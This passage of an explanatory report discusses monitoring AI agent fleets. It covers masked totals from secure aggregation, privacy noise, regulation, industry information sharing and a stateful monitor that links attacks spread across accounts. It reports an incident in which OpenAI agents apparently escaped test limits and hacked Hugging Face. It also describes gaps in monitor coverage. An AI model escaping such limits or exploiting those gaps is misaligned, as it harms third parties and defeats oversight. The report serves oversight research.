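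Even a single message can reveal a company's total. If every estimate and target starts at zero and the targets have the same weight as the logs, P's first message to A is exactly one third of P's total. A can multiply it by three to get 90 thousand, subtract its own 60 thousand actions on P, and learn how much business its competitor does there.

Checking only whether the logs agree requires much less data. The check A + B = P + Q uses four totals an hour and no transcripts. If each total has a standard error of 1,000 actions, the difference between the two sides has a standard deviation of 2,000, and an error in one total has to reach about 6,000, or three standard deviations, to be noticeable. With 20 providers and 50 hosts, the standard deviation would be about 8,400 and the threshold about 25,000. Large fleets would therefore need separate checks on smaller groups of logs.

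### Adding up totals that nobody discloses

Cryptographers have developed a technique, called secure aggregation, for calculating a sum without revealing the numbers in it. Pairs of participants agree on secret random numbers, or masks. One member of each pair adds the mask and the other subtracts it, so the masks cancel when the monitor adds everything up. For the fleet's basic check, in thousands:

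| Log holder | Contribution to A + B − P − Q | Masks | Number sent to the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider A | 100 | +412 − 265 | 247 |
| Provider B | 100 | −412 + 87 | −225 |
| Host P | −90 | −87 + 530 | 353 |
| Host Q | −110 | −530 + 265 | −375 |
| Sum | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The monitor learns that the totals agree but not what they are. In this small version, A and P could work out B's total by pooling the masks they share with B. A practical system would therefore give every pair of holders a shared mask, and would choose the masks from a much larger range. If a holder drops out halfway, its masks don't cancel. Some protocols can recover them, but the fleet's check would still have to wait for the missing total.

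This secrecy does not weaken bad-data detection, because residuals depend only on how far the logs disagree. For all eight logs, the monitor needs only four discrepancies to run the tests, each being the difference between a provider's or host's total and the sum of the gateway's two counts for it. When the gateway reports 50 thousand from A to P instead of 60 thousand, the discrepancies are 10 thousand for A, 10 thousand for P and zero for B and Q. The monitor can use these four numbers and H to calculate all eight residuals in the earlier table, including the normalised residual of −7.30 that identifies the bad count.

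An organisation could therefore look for faulty logs across the fleet without learning how much traffic any company has. The log holders would have to send the masked numbers only to the monitor, because A could work out the gateway's figures from its own total and the discrepancy. Estimating the traffic would still require the actual counts. Secure aggregation also doesn't stop a holder from entering a false number, and somebody would still have to look at the records to find the cause of a discrepancy.

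### What privacy noise does to the tests

Totals can reveal something about individual customers, especially large ones. Differential privacy limits this by adding random noise to each published number. A parameter, ε, sets the strength of the protection. Including or excluding one customer can change the probability of any published result by a factor of at most e^ε, which is about 2.7 when ε is 1. The noise usually added to a count has a standard deviation of √2/ε times the most that one customer can add to the count.

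Noise doesn't affect the rank test, because H stays the same, but it makes errors harder to detect. The table shows the effect on the check A + B = P + Q if every holder adds noise with ε equal to 1:

| Most actions an hour that the noise has to hide | Standard deviation of the noise in each total | Error in one total that stands out |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0 | 6,000 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 6,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,400 | 10,400 |
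| 10,000 | 14,100 | 85,000 |

Noise that hides a single action barely weakens the check, but noise that hides a customer who accounts for a tenth of A's traffic makes it nearly useless. Unlike most errors in logs, this noise has a known variance, which the monitor can add to R. If the monitor ignored noise with a standard deviation of 1,400, the chi-squared test would raise a false alarm in about a quarter of hours instead of one in twenty.

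Publishing totals more frequently weakens the protection, because a customer who is active all day appears in 24 hourly totals. Keeping ε at 1 for the whole day would require 24 times as much noise in each hourly total, or about 34,000 actions on a total of 100,000. The same amount of noise in one daily total of 2.4 million would cause an error of only 1.4%.

Secure aggregation lets the holders combine their totals before adding noise, so they add it only once. With enough noise to hide 1,000 actions, this lowers the smallest detectable error from 10,400 to about 7,300. The discrepancy is also less sensitive than the totals, because a customer's actions increase a provider's total and a host's total equally and so cancel out unless one of the logs records them wrongly.

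Companies could instead publish summaries of how customers use their models. Clio, a system that Anthropic described in 2024, groups similar conversations and reports on the groups that are large enough. Suppose A reported that 60% of its actions went to P, rounded to the nearest percentage point. This figure and the four totals would together make the fleet observable, and the rounding would add an error of only about 300 actions. But the figure would be a critical measurement, so nobody could check it against the other logs. Omitting small groups also makes these summaries less suitable for safety monitoring, because the behaviour of most concern may be too rare to appear.

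### Who can demand the data

Grid reliability coordinators can require companies to supply data that the companies might not choose to publish. Under IRO-010, a binding North American standard, each coordinator must specify the data it needs, how often and by what deadline. The companies it lists must supply the data and agree with the coordinator on a process for resolving conflicting data. Reliability standards became mandatory in the United States in 2007, after the 2003 blackout.

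No AI monitor has comparable powers. The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to log events automatically, and companies to keep the logs for at least six months. But legislators postponed the high-risk rules in 2026, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's third annex and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The chapter on general-purpose models, which has applied since August 2025, requires providers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, but not routine traffic. Many coding agents would fall outside the high-risk category, and under the logging rules each company keeps its own records, so they aren't combined.

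In the United States, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes its approach as trusting companies to disclose evidence about risks while giving government bodies the power to verify their claims.

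Audits remain voluntary in California. Another state law creates government-credentialed auditors but doesn't oblige developers to use them, and the criteria for choosing the auditors aren't due until May 2027 (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). Developers' duties could grow, because in September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to draw up recommendations on mandatory verification, auditors working inside companies and wider incident reporting. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced next steps on 18 November.

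Incident reports can't replace regular counts. They cover only events that somebody noticed and thought serious enough to report, so a month without reports could mean that the fleet was safe or that nobody searched it well. Reporting rules may also be unclear when an incident involves two organisations. In July 2026, several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts models and datasets. That September, Chi Onwurah, the chair of a House of Commons committee, wrote to the British government to ask what reporting requirements applied to such incidents and whether they were adequate (House of Commons, 2026).

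### What AI companies share voluntarily

In the main agreement between AI companies, made in March 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, agreed to share information about vulnerabilities in models, threats such as suspected attackers, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists the six companies in the pilot as Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

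A member could warn the others about an attacker, but the agreement's three categories don't include usage counts, such as the hourly totals that a consistency check needs. The forum deliberately limited the scope so that the information would be useful to the teams receiving it. It also argues that companies will share less if they fear penalties, legal liability or a loss of competitive advantage. These fears would apply to traffic totals too, which is a reason to start with masked totals.

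The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, a progress update from February 2026, reports that members have exchanged security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). The forum plans to try sharing with other AI companies. It already has legal and technical arrangements for confidential exchange, which must also comply with competition law, and these might be the easiest place to add a test of masked totals. But six companies wouldn't cover a fleet. The check also needs tool hosts, and any provider outside the group would cause an unexplained excess in the hosts' totals.

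### When an evaluator sees evidence that others can't

A company can also give one outside organisation access to data that it won't publish. Anthropic did this for METR, an independent evaluator, which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

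Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to protect confidential information that could accelerate other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions, and it had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted information and whether its findings depended on the redactions. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

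A British parliamentary committee then asked for the full report. In a letter of 4 December, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, Pip White (2026), declined to provide it and accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne (2026), replied the same day that commercial sensitivity didn't rule out confidential disclosure, and asked to receive the report in confidence by 11 December.

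The assessment concerned research inside one company, not a deployed fleet, but a fleet monitor could end up with similar terms. Outsiders would then have the monitor's estimate without the readings behind it, so they couldn't calculate the residuals. A monitor could reduce this problem by negotiating in advance for the right to publish H, the discrepancies and the test results, which reveal much less than the logs. Outsiders could then check the calculation, but not whether the log holders had reported their numbers honestly.

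### Pooling evidence across accounts

Even within one company, combining records can reveal things that no single record shows. Most safety monitors judge one conversation at a time, so they can miss a harmful project that someone has spread across several accounts. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a monitor that remembers suspicious activity and connects it across accounts. It works in four stages:

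1. A language model gives each new request a suspicion score between 0 and 1.
2. Software converts the request and its context into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
3. It compares the embedding with the centres of existing clusters of similar activity. The request joins the nearest cluster or, if none is close enough, starts a new one.
4. If the request is suspicious enough, or its cluster has collected enough evidence from different sessions, a language model reads the most suspicious entries together and decides whether to refuse the request.

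The software compares a request with the clusters instead of with every past conversation, and it rarely runs the final stage, so about 99% of traffic has almost no extra delay.

Brown and colleagues tested the monitor on simulated traffic, in which they mixed cyberattacks with harmless conversations from coding and web agents. They compared it with a standard monitor that used the same language model but looked at one conversation at a time:

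| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attack campaigns caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Stateful | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |

The stateful monitor also caught campaigns about 30% earlier. In the heavier traffic, it caught 85.0% of campaigns while refusing 4.3% of harmless conversations, and its slowest detections came after about 25 harmful steps. The standard monitor would have had to refuse 9.0% of harmless conversations to catch as many campaigns.

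Brown and colleagues report that the advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows very large. The table doesn't show this directly, because its two halves use different refusal rates and the stricter setting accounts for part of the fall in campaigns caught. But real traffic could easily contain 1,000 harmless conversations for every harmful one. At a refusal rate of 1.47%, a monitor would then refuse about 15 harmless conversations for each harmful one, even if it caught all the harmful ones. The same language model also did both the scoring and the final judging, so an error in the scoring could recur in the final judgment.

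### Content and counts

The stateful monitor detects patterns in what people and agents write, whereas state estimation detects disagreement between counts. The fleet's tests would miss a campaign that produces 100 harmful actions in an hour, so somebody would have to read the content to find it. If every log records those actions correctly, the residuals are zero, and 100 actions are only a tenth of one log's standard error.

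Cooperation between companies is much harder when the monitor reads content. The stateful monitor has to keep suspicious transcripts and embeddings of past requests, which could conflict with a zero-retention contract. It also can't connect accounts at A with accounts at B unless the two companies share some data. They could exchange the centres of suspicious clusters, much as grid areas exchange boundary values, but the centres would be comparable only if both companies used the same embedding model. An embedding can also reveal a good deal about the text it came from. Nobody appears to have tested this across companies.

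Counts could help establish how much of the traffic a content monitor covers. Suppose A's monitor reads the requests behind 92,000 actions in an hour, but the hosts' labelled logs record 100,000 actions by A's agents. If the logs are sound, 8,000 actions came from requests that the monitor never read. A high detection rate on the requests it did read would give no information about those 8,000 actions.
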